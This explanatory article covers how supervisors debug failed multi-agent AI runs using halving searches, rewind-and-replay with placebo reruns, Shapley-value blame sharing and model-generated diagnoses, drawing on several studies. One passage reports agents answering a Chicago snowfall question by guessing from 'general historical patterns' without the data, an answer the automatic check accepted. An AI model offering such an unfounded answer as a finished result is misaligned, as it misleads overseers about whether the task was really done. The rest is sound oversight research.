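Checking every step in order would be worse if the checks were equally unreliable. If the error is at step 45, the supervisor has to judge 44 sound states and one faulty one correctly. With 90% accuracy per check, the chance of that is 0.9⁴⁵, or less than 1%. Someone who has read every step will usually understand the work better and make fewer mistakes per check, but they would have to make far fewer to make up for the extra checks.

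Repeating the checks makes the search more reliable. If three people make each check independently and the majority decides, each decision is right 97.2% of the time, and the whole search succeeds about 82% of the time. This takes 21 checks, or about 15 on average if the third person checks only when the first two disagree.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in sorted lists, where a program searches for an item using comparisons that are sometimes wrong. *Skyline Computation with Noisy Comparisons* (2017) describes a method that checks that the item is still in the current range before halving the range again. If a check reveals an earlier mistake, the search can back up. *Compressed Communication Complexity of Longest Common Prefixes* (2018) notes that the number of comparisons still grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

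A check that is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a perfect check. At that accuracy, a lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) suggests that a reliable search through 90 steps needs at least about a dozen checks on average. The bound is for long lists, so this figure is approximate, but it is far below 90. If the search ends at a step that turns out to be fine, one of the earlier checks was probably wrong, and it is better for the supervisor to back up and repeat those checks than to blame the step.

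### When the midpoint looks fine

This assumes that mistakes are random. When people trace agents, many of their mistakes will have the same cause, which is that the error isn't visible yet. The quote run has nine steps, so a supervisor might first look at the work after step 5. Nothing about the old price list stands out, so the supervisor moves on to steps 6 to 9, where the checks lead to the rounding at step 6. The search seems to have worked because it found a real fault, but the supervisor never goes back to step 3.

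Asking two more people wouldn't help if they looked at the same file without knowing the current price, because all three would call the work sound. The calculation that gave 82% assumes independent mistakes, so it doesn't apply here. In Huo and colleagues' illustration, a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50. The first check in a 90-step run would come at step 45, before the error is visible, so the supervisor would search the second half even though the wrong decision is in the first.

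The work at a midpoint can also contain a fault that did not cause the failure. For example, an agent's search may have returned incomplete results, but a later agent may fill the gap. A supervisor who mistakes the gap for the cause will search the first half of the run, although the error that ruined it came later. AI models that search a log by halves face the same problem.

The supervisor can make the check more reliable by comparing the work with something outside the run. For a price of €12.40, "Is this the current price?" is a better question than "Does this look right?" because it has a definite answer that anyone with the current list can give. With that question, the check after step 5 fails and the search leads back to step 3. The search still finds only one of the two faults, so the supervisor has to check the total again after replacing the price list.

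The supervisor can make such comparisons only at some points, for example when one agent hands a price, a file or a total to another. But the first check does not have to be in the middle. In a 90-step run, the supervisor can make it anywhere from step 26 to step 64 and still need no more than seven checks, because neither part has more than 64 steps and six more checks are enough to search 64 steps. If an agent hands over a price at step 30, the supervisor can check it there instead of trying to make sense of half-finished work at step 45.

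## Rewinding a run and changing one step

A supervisor who has narrowed a failure down to one step still has only a suspicion. If the system can return to an earlier state, the supervisor can test the suspicion by replay:

1. Restore the run to the state just before the suspected step.
2. Change one thing there, such as a message, a plan or an action.
3. Let the same agents carry on from that point.
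4. Compare the result with what they do from the same point without the change.

The fourth step is easy to leave out, and the first can be hard to do.

### Getting back to the earlier state

AGDebugger, the tool tested in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, saves every agent's state before each message. When a user edits an old message, it restores the state from that moment and starts a new branch, so the original run remains available for comparison. For an agent that browses the web, the saved state is little more than the page's address and scroll position, and the page may have changed since. Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, who built the tool, consider this good enough because the agents check where they are before they continue.

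*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method called SymTrace. It records every answer the agents get from a language model or a tool. To return to step 40, it restarts the system and supplies the recorded answers for steps 1 to 39, stopping if any request differs from the original run. From step 40 onwards, the agents get new answers from the model and the tools.

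The agents in ReplayRCA, the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, work in a simulated online shop, so the software can rewind a run exactly to an earlier point. It repeats every action up to that point and checks that each result matches the recorded one.

All three methods let a supervisor replay a failure only if someone has prepared the system beforehand. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) couldn't replay the failed runs in Who&When because the published logs contain only messages, so they ran the tasks again and saved the states themselves. They found that adding the ability to replay runs to an agent system took considerable engineering work.

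### AGDebugger with a time limit

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger in a two-part study with 14 people, using two failed runs of Magentic-One. In one run, the agents had to find the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season and report his at-bats. They misread a table of statistics and tended to return the figures for a more famous player. The participants knew the correct answers.

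In the first part, six people looked for the errors in both runs, with 15 minutes for each. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version without rewind for the other. They read for about 10 minutes before trying an edit. In that time, someone reading at an average speed would get through only about a third of either log. Their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions, although five of the six preferred AGDebugger. The result gives no evidence that replay improves a diagnosis made in 15 minutes, but it doesn't show that replay is useless for diagnosis, because participants had only about five minutes left to experiment after reading.

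In the second part, eight other people each had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. They received a list of the errors found in the first part, so much of the diagnosis was already done. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Only two of the eight got the agents to the right answer.

Both successful edits were to early messages. One person told the agents to try writing code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the plan so that the agents sorted the table first. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits had less effect because, in a long conversation, a model may give more weight to the old messages than to the edited one. Early edits may also have worked better because they made the agents redo more of the run, giving them more chances to avoid the mistake regardless of the edit's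 content. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't include reruns without an edit. Luck alone is a less likely explanation because the agents had consistently failed both tasks, but there were only two successes.

The participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked. Some changed a message, saw the agents do much the same as before, and couldn't tell whether their idea was wrong or the agents had ignored the change. One resorted to capital letters when telling the agents not to summarise a whole page.

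### Why one successful rerun proves little

A run can end differently even if nobody changes anything. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Just over half of the repeats failed (85 of 162), and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A failed run can also succeed when it is repeated without changes.

Suppose a failed run has a 28% chance of recovering by itself, about the average Canale and Soulis found when they restarted runs at random steps. A supervisor who tries three useless edits, one after another, will see at least one success 63% of the time (1 − 0.72³).

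An unchanged rerun guards against crediting an edit with such a success. It starts from the same point with the agent's original action, and so shows how often the run would have recovered anyway. Canale and Soulis call it a placebo and subtract its success rate from that of the changed run. For a replacement action a′ at step t, where the agent originally did a, their score is

R(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a)

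Y is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is the number of continuations of each kind, which they set at 5. They call this score causal repair and report it in percentage points.

In one of their examples, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued a series of refunds, emailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. According to the automatic check, the only fault was a missing or incomplete email. Thirteen AI models each read the failed run and proposed one change:

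| Proposed change | Models | Success after the change | Success of the unchanged rerun | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a different email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

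In the first row, the score is 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8, or 80 points. In the last row, it is 0/5 − 3/5 = −0.6, or −60 points. The €2.66 was apparently correct, since the check had found nothing wrong with the refunds, and the change made it wrong. Without the change, the agent carried on from step 42, presumably wrote a new email, and succeeded three times out of five. Comparing the two results shows that the change spoiled a run that often recovered. Someone who saw only the 0 of 5 would conclude that the change had done nothing.

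Five continuations of each kind is a small sample. If a change made no difference and three of the ten continuations succeeded, all three would come from the same group about 17% of the time. Six successes would split 5 to 1, in either direction, about 5% of the time. There is little doubt about step 43, because the nine proposed emails together succeeded in 43 of 45 continuations. A supervisor will rarely have that much evidence. If they had only one changed and one unchanged rerun, each with the same 28% chance of recovery, a useless edit would succeed while the unchanged rerun failed about 20% of the time.

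Other researchers use similar controls. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) repeats the original action at least three times instead of relying on the recorded ending, and compares the average result with the results of four alternative actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention an earlier repair method, REFLECT, that was tested against a placebo and a repair at the wrong step.

### How often a failure goes away by itself

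Luan and colleagues restarted 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems from the beginning, without telling the agents anything about the failure. Each system had up to three attempts per task. Only 37 of the failed runs (6.90%) then succeeded, and the rate ranged from 3.80% to 8.84% across the systems. Feedback did not raise the overall rate, which was 4.29% when the system first had to reflect on its failed answer and 3.73% when another agent criticised the answer.

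These rates are far below the 27.7% that Canale and Soulis got by restarting at a random step, even though Luan and colleagues allowed three attempts. Much of the difference is probably due to task difficulty. Luan and colleagues' systems had failed 536 of their first 600 attempts, and a system that nearly always fails a kind of task will usually fail it again. Most of the failures in ReplayRCA came from an agent that completed 43% to 100% of its tasks on the first attempt, depending on their type and difficulty, so its failures were more likely to be slips it could avoid next time.

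Results from DoVer show a similar pattern. DoVer automates what people did by hand with AGDebugger. A language model picks a suspected step, rewrites an instruction or the plan, and reruns the agents from that step three times.

| Test set | Failed at the first attempt | Reruns that succeeded after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Web questions from AssistantBench | 26 of 28 (93%) | 17.6% |
| GAIA questions used in Who&When | 26 of 29 (90%) | 17.6% |
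| Other GAIA questions, all at the easiest level | 26 of 45 (58%) | 27.5% |
| Mathematics problems from GSMPlus | 214 of 2,400 (9%) | 49.0% |

Ma and colleagues also think harder questions explain the lower rates in the first two rows. The last row is for a different agent system, so the four rows aren't fully comparable. That system solved 91% of the problems on the first attempt, so some of its failures may have been bad luck, and some of the 49% would probably have succeeded if rerun without any change. Ma and colleagues didn't do any unchanged reruns, so it's unclear how many.

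How often an unchanged rerun succeeds also depends on which failures are chosen and where the rerun starts. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They then restarted the run, unchanged, at its first irreversible action and discarded it if more than one of five continuations succeeded. Among the failures they kept, the average success rate in this test was 3.5%. The same failures recovered far more often when rerun from random steps. When the models chose a step in the first quarter of a run, the unchanged rerun from there succeeded 19% of the time, but at the final step it never did, because repeating the last action only reproduces the old ending. A supervisor therefore cannot take the recovery rate from another study or another step, and has to start the unchanged rerun exactly where the changed one starts.

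### When the change doesn't help

If the run still fails after a change, the suspicion may be wrong, or the agents may not have carried out the change. Ma and colleagues therefore classify a suspicion as validated if at least two of three reruns succeed, and as refuted only if the agents did what the change required in at least two reruns but made little progress. A third category covers changes that helped but didn't lead to success, and the remaining tests are inconclusive. On the two harder test sets, 105 of 171 tests (61%) were inconclusive, compared with 18 of 63 (29%) on the easier GAIA questions.

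In one refuted case, the model's hypothesis was that the browsing agent had never found a data file. The changed instruction was to open the file, which the agent had already done. The agent opened it again and the run still failed, so failure to find the file was not the cause. In an inconclusive case, the changed instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time and never got there. Ma and colleagues then gave the agent a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files, after which DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive.

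When an edit fails, it's worth checking whether the agents followed it before moving on to another suspected cause. Participants in the AGDebugger study had this difficulty. Some made the reasonable request that the browsing agent visit three websites before answering, but the agent could handle only one task per instruction.

A correct suspicion can also look wrong if the run contains several faults. In ReplayRCA, the automatic check found at least three kinds of error in each of 13 failures. The models' single changes raised the success rate for these by only 13.4 points on average, compared with 73.5 points for 12 failures in which only a refund and a proper email were missing. In the case of the wrong quote, correcting either the price list or the rounding alone still leaves a wrong total, so a test that records only right or wrong would make both look correct.

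### What the models achieved after the fact

On the 62 failures in ReplayRCA, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score of the 13 models, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63). The lowest score was +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model diagnoses best. There were five failures that no model could repair.

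The choice of step mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose which step to change, but only +28.1 when Canale and Soulis made it change the last one.

No human was tested, and the models' scores are a poor guide to what a supervisor could achieve. The traces averaged 14,347 tokens, which would take an average reader about 45 minutes to read once, assuming roughly three quarters of a word per token. The models could change only one action and could not send the agent instructions, whereas a supervisor can usually explain to an agent what to do. That might make a person's repairs more effective, but nobody has tested this by comparing them with reruns in which nothing was changed.

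### Intervening before an irreversible action

In the live version of the benchmark, Canale and Soulis tested five models as supervisors. Each model could intervene once per run, just before an irreversible action. It also had to determine whether the run was failing, because the 62 failing runs were mixed with 25 that were on course to succeed.

| Model supervisor | Causal repair, live | Causal repair, after the fact | Interventions in runs heading for success |
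|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | +47.1 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | not tested | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | +32.3 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | +37.1 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | +45.2 | 3 of 25 |

The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's two scores is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The model intervened in all 62 failing runs, so it didn't overlook the failures. But 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, instead of correcting the agent's next action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other four models. GPT-6.1 Sol also tended to step in early. That used up its only intervention, so the agent had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

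The restriction to irreversible actions probably doesn't explain the gap, because 90% of the steps GPT-6.1 Sol chose after the fact were ones where it could also have intervened live. Knowing that the run had failed, and seeing how, may have helped it choose a better moment. People might also find it harder to choose the right moment live, but this is a guess based on one model.

A human supervisor would also have to make many more decisions live. A run contained 17 irreversible actions on average, and up to 38. Even at one minute per action, checking them would take 17 minutes in an average run, and someone watching several runs would be tempted to approve most actions without looking closely. Reviewing only the actions that could do serious harm would take less time but would let some smaller errors through.

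### A repair that works may not be at the cause

Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the document or making it issue the right refund can rescue the run, and both steps earn full credit. Benchmarks scored against human labels would accept only one of them.

A repair can also work around the fault without fixing it. The participant in the AGDebugger study got the right answer by having the agents write code, but the browsing agent was still no better at reading tables. The next task that needs a table may fail in the same way.

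Sometimes a rerun passes the automatic check even though the fault remains. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never found the weather data. After an unguided restart they still didn't have it, but they answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the check accepted the answer. A supervisor who looked only at the result would think the problem was solved.

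If the deadline is close, a late repair may be all the supervisor needs. Afterwards, replay can also help find where the failure began. For example, if correcting the refund at step 40 rescues the run, the supervisor can then try a change at step 5. If that change works better than an unchanged rerun from step 5, the run was already on course to fail by step 5, or at least likely to.

### Actions that can't be undone

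Replay can return the agents to an earlier state, but it can't undo actions they have already taken, such as sending an email. If a supervisor tests a correction to the wrong quote by rerunning the agents five times with it and five times without it, the customer could get ten more emails, at least five of them wrong. The reruns therefore need a separate copy of the system in which the email tool records messages without sending them. Tools that issue refunds, place orders or delete files need to work the same way.

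SymTrace supplies the recorded results of the actions before the chosen step instead of repeating those actions. If an agent placed an order at step 10 of the original run, it receives the recorded confirmation during the replay, but no order exists in the test copy. If the agent then looks for the order at step 20, it will fail for a reason unrelated to the original failure. Luan and colleagues say that such cases need a reset environment or a saved copy of the outside service, but they didn't exclude runs that had neither from their evaluation.

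### Runs that don't repeat

Even when a replay restores the recorded steps exactly, the live steps that follow can go differently. In one case, this happened because Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered the first time. SymTrace reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when the system restarted from the beginning. Its advantage was about 10 percentage points when it preserved two or three recorded events and about 26 points when it preserved nine or more, so replay helps most when the suspected step comes late in a long run.

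More reruns average out random differences of this kind, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that they generally can't remove an error that shifts every rerun in the same direction. Suppose someone replaces the old price list before the supervisor restores the quote run to step 3. The unchanged rerun then reads the new list and arrives at €2,600, the same as the rerun in which the supervisor corrects the price. However often the supervisor repeats the comparison, the old list will seem to have made no difference.

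### The time that replays take

Rewinding to a late step is faster than starting again, but a fair comparison needs many continuations. Testing three suspected steps requires 30 if each step gets five continuations with the change and five without it. If each continuation takes four minutes, running them one after another takes two hours, while running all 30 at once in separate copies takes four minutes. ReplayRCA used 6,258 continuations in total.

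A supervisor with 15 minutes will usually have to do the reruns in parallel or accept weaker evidence. The system could also start unchanged reruns from several points in the run as soon as someone reports a failure. These don't require a diagnosis, so they could finish while the supervisor is still reading, leaving only the changed reruns to do. If most of the unchanged reruns succeed, the failure was probably intermittent, and the supervisor may be able to meet the deadline by restarting the run and carefully checking the new result. None of these studies tested this arrangement with people.

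## Dividing an outcome among the agents' decisions

A replay can show whether one change would have made a failed run succeed. When two agents both made mistakes, a supervisor may also want to know how much each mistake worsened the result, for example to decide which agent to repair first. Several aids quantify each decision's contribution to the result. Most use the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game.

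### Two advisers and seven points

Suppose a supervisor loses a game in which one AI gave advice on defence and another on offence, as in the naval experiment. The supervisor replays it with better advice from one or both, and gets these invented results:

| Advice corrected | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Offence only | 1 |
| Defence only | 5 |
| Both | 7 |

To find the Shapley values, we list every order in which the supervisor could make the corrections and average what each correction adds:

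| Order | Defence adds | Offence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defence first | 5 | 2 |
| Offence first | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The defence advice gets a share of 5.5 points and the offence advice 1.5, which add up to 7. For n corrections, the share of correction i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the gain from making the corrections in the set S, |S| is the number of corrections in S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the corrections in S come before i. The shares add up to the total gain, and a correction that never changes anything gets a share of 0.

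A supervisor who corrects only the offence advice gains 1 point and misses the other 6. They may also conclude that the offence advice hardly matters, although the same correction adds 2 points once the defence advice is right. Perhaps the carrier then survives long enough for a better attack to succeed. The interaction between the corrections is the joint gain minus the two separate gains, 7 − 5 − 1 = 1. The Shapley value splits this point equally between the two corrections.

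### When testing one correction at a time misleads

The interaction is small in this game, but it can decide the whole result. With the same agents, the quote is right only if the supervisor corrects both the price list and the rounding. If each correction is tested separately and the quote is scored as right or wrong, neither correction gets any credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each one half. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces the losses of financial agents, describes the same even split when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the loss.

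The shares change if we measure the error in euros. Correcting the price list alone brings the quote €200 closer to the right total, correcting the rounding alone brings it €80 closer, and correcting both removes the whole €220 error. The price list's share is then €170 and the rounding's is €50. So depending on how the supervisor scores the quote, the two faults are equally important or the price list is more than three times as important as the rounding.

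Testing steps one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. Shah built an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. His formula implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides it afresh. If the agent reruns from the first step, it decides both afresh, and the chance of failure falls from 100% to 9%. If it redoes only the second, the chance falls to 30%. The separate effects are therefore 91 and 70 percentage points, which add up to 161, although the two steps together account for only 91. Shah's program estimated Shapley shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each. He knew the correct shares because he had planted the cause himself, and he reports no such check on a real agent failure.

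### What passes through the other agents

Changing one decision usually changes later ones. If a doctor gives a different drug, the patient's condition changes, and so do the treatments that the doctor and any AI adviser choose next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) splits a decision's effect on the outcome into the part that comes through changes in the situation, such as the patient's condition, and the part that comes through later decisions.

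Their method compares three outcomes:

- Y₀ is what actually happened.
- Y₁ is the expected outcome if the decision changes and everything after it responds.
- Y_A is the expected outcome if the original decision stands but every later agent acts as it would have acted after the change.

An ordinary replay can estimate Y₁. Estimating Y_A takes more work, because the software has to record what the agents do in the changed run and impose those actions on the original one. The formulas are then:

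- Total effect = Y₁ − Y₀
- Effect through agents = Y_A − Y₀
- Reverse state effect = Y_A − Y₁
- Total effect = effect through agents − reverse state effect

The last line follows from the first three by arithmetic. The reverse state effect is how much the outcome would rise or fall if the change affected the later agents' choices but not the environment.

In the main example, a simulated clinician and an AI treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overruled the AI and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had about an 82% chance of success.

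| Scenario | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| What happened (Y₀) | 0 |
| Only the later decisions change (Y_A) | 0.374 |
| The treatment at step 10 changes and everything responds (Y₁) | 0.82 |

The later decisions of the clinician and the AI carry 0.374 of the effect (45.6%), and the patient's condition carries the remaining 0.446 (54.4%).

Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part. They suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's later responses should bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision. This implies that the AI's responses account for 26.5% of the effect and the clinician's own later choices for about 19%. In a larger test, they compared the effects that passed through the clinician alone and the AI alone with the effect that passed through both. The separate effects differed from the joint one by up to 95%, so measuring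 each agent separately and adding up the results would have been misleading.

The split describes how a change spreads, not how important the decision was. In a second simulation, two actors deliver coloured objects on instructions from a language model, the planner. Triantafyllou and colleagues made one actor pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and in a separate test had the planner order that switch. Both changes had the same total effect. The planner's order worked entirely through the actor's response, because the planner can't move anything itself. The actor's own choice also worked through the environment, because crossing a square carries a smaller penalty when the actor holds an object of the same colour.

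The two parts can also have opposite signs. Based on the published rewards, the actor's switch gained about 30 points on average, before discounting later rewards. But crossing the four green squares with the pink object would have lost about 120 more points than crossing them with the green one. The part through the agents is therefore about −90 and the part through the environment about +120. A statement such as "45.6% passed through the agents" makes sense only if both parts have the same sign.

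A low share can also mislead a supervisor about their own role. The simulated clinician's share of the effect shrank as they accepted the AI's advice more often, and it reached zero when they never overruled the AI. A supervisor who approves everything would therefore have a share of zero, even though they could have stopped the error.

#### What the method has to assume

The record of a failed treatment doesn't show how the patient would have responded to another drug. To estimate this, Triantafyllou and colleagues need a model of how the patient's condition and the agents' choices depend on what came before, and they make two assumptions about chance.

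The first is that the random influences on different events are independent. An unrecorded outage that disrupts two agents at once would violate this.

The second assumption, which they call noise monotonicity, is that better luck never leads to a worse outcome, whatever the treatment. This requires an agreed ordering of outcomes. A luckier patient does at least as well as a less lucky one under every treatment, so the assumption rules out a hidden trait that makes one drug work better and another work worse. Data from past treatments can't settle whether the assumption holds, because two models can fit the same records equally well and still imply different outcomes for the treatments a patient didn't receive.

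Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated their analysis of the sepsis simulation with five other ways of ordering the outcomes and reached similar conclusions. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides one run's result among its actions in a related way, and also uses the recorded run as evidence about the luck involved.

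### Separate forecasts for separate goals

An aid called reward decomposition works before the outcome is known. It applies to agents that learn to predict how much reward each action will bring. Normally such an agent produces a single number for each action. With reward decomposition, it learns a separate prediction for each type of reward, and the total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and Q_c is the future reward of type c that the agent expects. In an invented example, an adviser compares two attacks:

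| Action | Damage to the enemy | Damage to own carrier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send three aircraft | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| Send one aircraft | +3 | −2 | +1 |

A supervisor who saw only the totals would learn just that the adviser prefers three aircraft. The separate forecasts show that it predicts twice as much damage to its own carrier. If the carrier then loses nine points, the supervisor can also tell which forecast was wrong.

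*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested these forecasts on 124 people at Oregon State University who had no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and predicted which target it would attack in each of 14 decisions. After each prediction, one group saw only what the agent did. Another also saw the forecasts as bars, a third also saw maps of the features that influenced the forecasts, and a fourth also saw both the bars and the maps. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

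People who saw both aids scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but people who saw only the bars or only the maps did not. When Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, people who had seen the bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the result for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The bars also exposed a fault in the agent that would be hard to find from its behaviour alone. The agent predicted heavy losses from attacking its own side, even though it never did so when it had another choice. These forecasts reflected its training, when it had sometimes attacked at random. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars.

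The aids didn't make people consistently better at predicting what the agent would do, and no group improved over time. In three of the 14 decisions, people with both aids made the worst predictions and those with neither made the best. The time limit was generous (12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the rest), but the group with both aids ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. Using both aids also added more time than using either the bars or the maps alone. A supervisor with a deadline may therefore do better with one well-chosen aid than with every available explanation.

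Newer tests measure something similar. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that the separate forecasts helped people judge which rewards an agent preferred, both in a driving simulation and in Pac-Man. Adding clips of the agent's behaviour didn't improve their judgements overall, though it helped in the driving simulation when the agent only slightly preferred one reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes two more studies in which people judged an agent's preferences. Knowing these preferences could help a supervisor explain a bad decision, but none of these studies had people trace a failure. Agents like those in the quoting system also don't normally learn a numerical forecast for each goal, so someone would have to build one.

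### Tracing a simulated market crash

The Shapley value can also divide an outcome among hundreds of decisions. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simulations in which language models act as workers, traders or social network users. The extreme events are episodes of very unstable inflation, very volatile share prices or strongly polarised opinions.

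The method treats every action by every agent as a player in the game. It measures an action's contribution by running the simulation with different sets of the original actions and replacing the rest with safe ones. The safe action is to hold one's shares in the market simulation, to work and spend 80% of one's money in the economy, and to do nothing in the social network. The method then adds up the contributions by agent, time step and type of behaviour.

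In the economic simulations, most of the risk usually built up early. When the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, most of it had built up by about 30% of the way through the run, on average. In the market and social network simulations, it usually built up shortly before the event. An early build-up would give a supervisor time to intervene, but these results come from only five runs for each combination of model and simulation.

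Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small group of agents usually drives the event. Their evidence is that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents contribute equally, was mostly between 0.33 and 0.61. The coefficient would be 0.5 if five of ten agents shared the risk equally and the other five contributed nothing, so these values don't show that only two or three agents were responsible.

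The method also leaves out the effect of one agent's action on another agent's choice. When Tang and colleagues replace an action, they replay the rest as recorded. If one trader's sale frightens nine others into selling, replacing the first sale doesn't stop the other nine. In the quote run, the calculating agent would still multiply €12 by 200 even if the old price list were replaced, so the price list would get no share of the failure.

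### From a share to a repair

The number of combinations doubles with every decision. The nine steps in the quote run give 512 combinations, and 20 decisions would give more than a million. An average run of Tang and colleagues' economic simulation contains about 338 actions, so the number of combinations has 102 digits.

Tang and colleagues therefore use 1,000 random orderings of the actions instead of every possible ordering. In small simulations with 20 actions, the pattern of the resulting scores nearly always closely matched that of the exact scores. But 1,000 orderings of 338 actions still require about 338,000 simulations. This is feasible when the software only recalculates prices or opinions, but it would be far slower if language models had to make new decisions each time.

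A supervisor with a deadline can calculate shares of the outcome for a short list of suspected mistakes. Three mistakes, each either corrected or left in place, give eight combinations, so running five continuations of each would take 40 runs. The supervisor needs a simulator or a safe copy of the system to run them, and a correction planned for step 6 may no longer fit if a correction at step 3 changes what the agents do next.

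The supervisor also has to decide what to replace a decision with when testing its effect. As *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, choosing which agents to keep or remove doesn't fully define what an agent's share measures. If the supervisor tests the writing agent in the quoting system by removing it, no wrong quote goes out, so the agent gets part of the blame even though it copied the total correctly. If the supervisor instead replaces its work with a correct copy of the same total, the agent gets no blame.

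Even a well-defined share doesn't measure how much a repair would improve the outcome. In the two-adviser example, the defence advice has a share of 5.5 points, but correcting it gains 5 points if the offence advice stays as it is, or 6 if the offence advice has already improved. The table of four results is therefore more useful than the two shares to a supervisor choosing a repair.

Replacing an action that has a high share of the risk does not always reduce the risk. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing the actions with the highest scores and measuring how much the risk fell. Their method beat four alternatives in 24 of 30 comparisons, although one set of market results appears under two models' names, presumably by mistake. In the economic simulation, replacing the top three actions reduced the risk by 36% with GPT-4o mini but increased it by 32% with Qwen-Plus. An action's share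 is an average over many combinations, so replacing an action with a high share can still increase the risk in the actual run.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results in which people seemed to think, wrongly, that Shapley explanations told them what to change. Explanations of what would have changed the result did help people decide what to do.

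Shares can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 reviews of cases such as suspicious payments. For some cases, a bar chart showed how much each feature had contributed to a model's risk score, using one of eight versions of the Shapley value. No version improved the reviewers' performance, but the charts consistently raised their confidence. Supervisors tracing a failure might react differently from reviewers judging individual cases, but a chart that divides blame between agents looks much the same and could have the same effect.

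Such confidence would be especially misplaced when the shares come from a few replays. If each result in the two-adviser table is an average of five games, and individual games have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the offence share of 1.5 runs from about −1 to +4. A supervisor who sees only "1.5" can't tell that correcting the offence advice might not help.

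## Diagnoses made by AI models as an aid

Replays and Shapley shares take many runs to compute. A supervisor in a hurry can instead give the log to an AI model and ask which agent and which step caused the failure. The model reads much faster than a person, but on the long runs in Who&When even the best methods name the wrong step about 70% of the time.

### Three ways to ask

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of putting the question to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

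- All at once: the model gets the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model gets one step at a time, decides whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- By halves: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains.

| Way of asking | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
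| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| By halves | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These figures are averages over the two kinds of system in Who&When, with and without the correct answer to the task. The two headline scores, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods.

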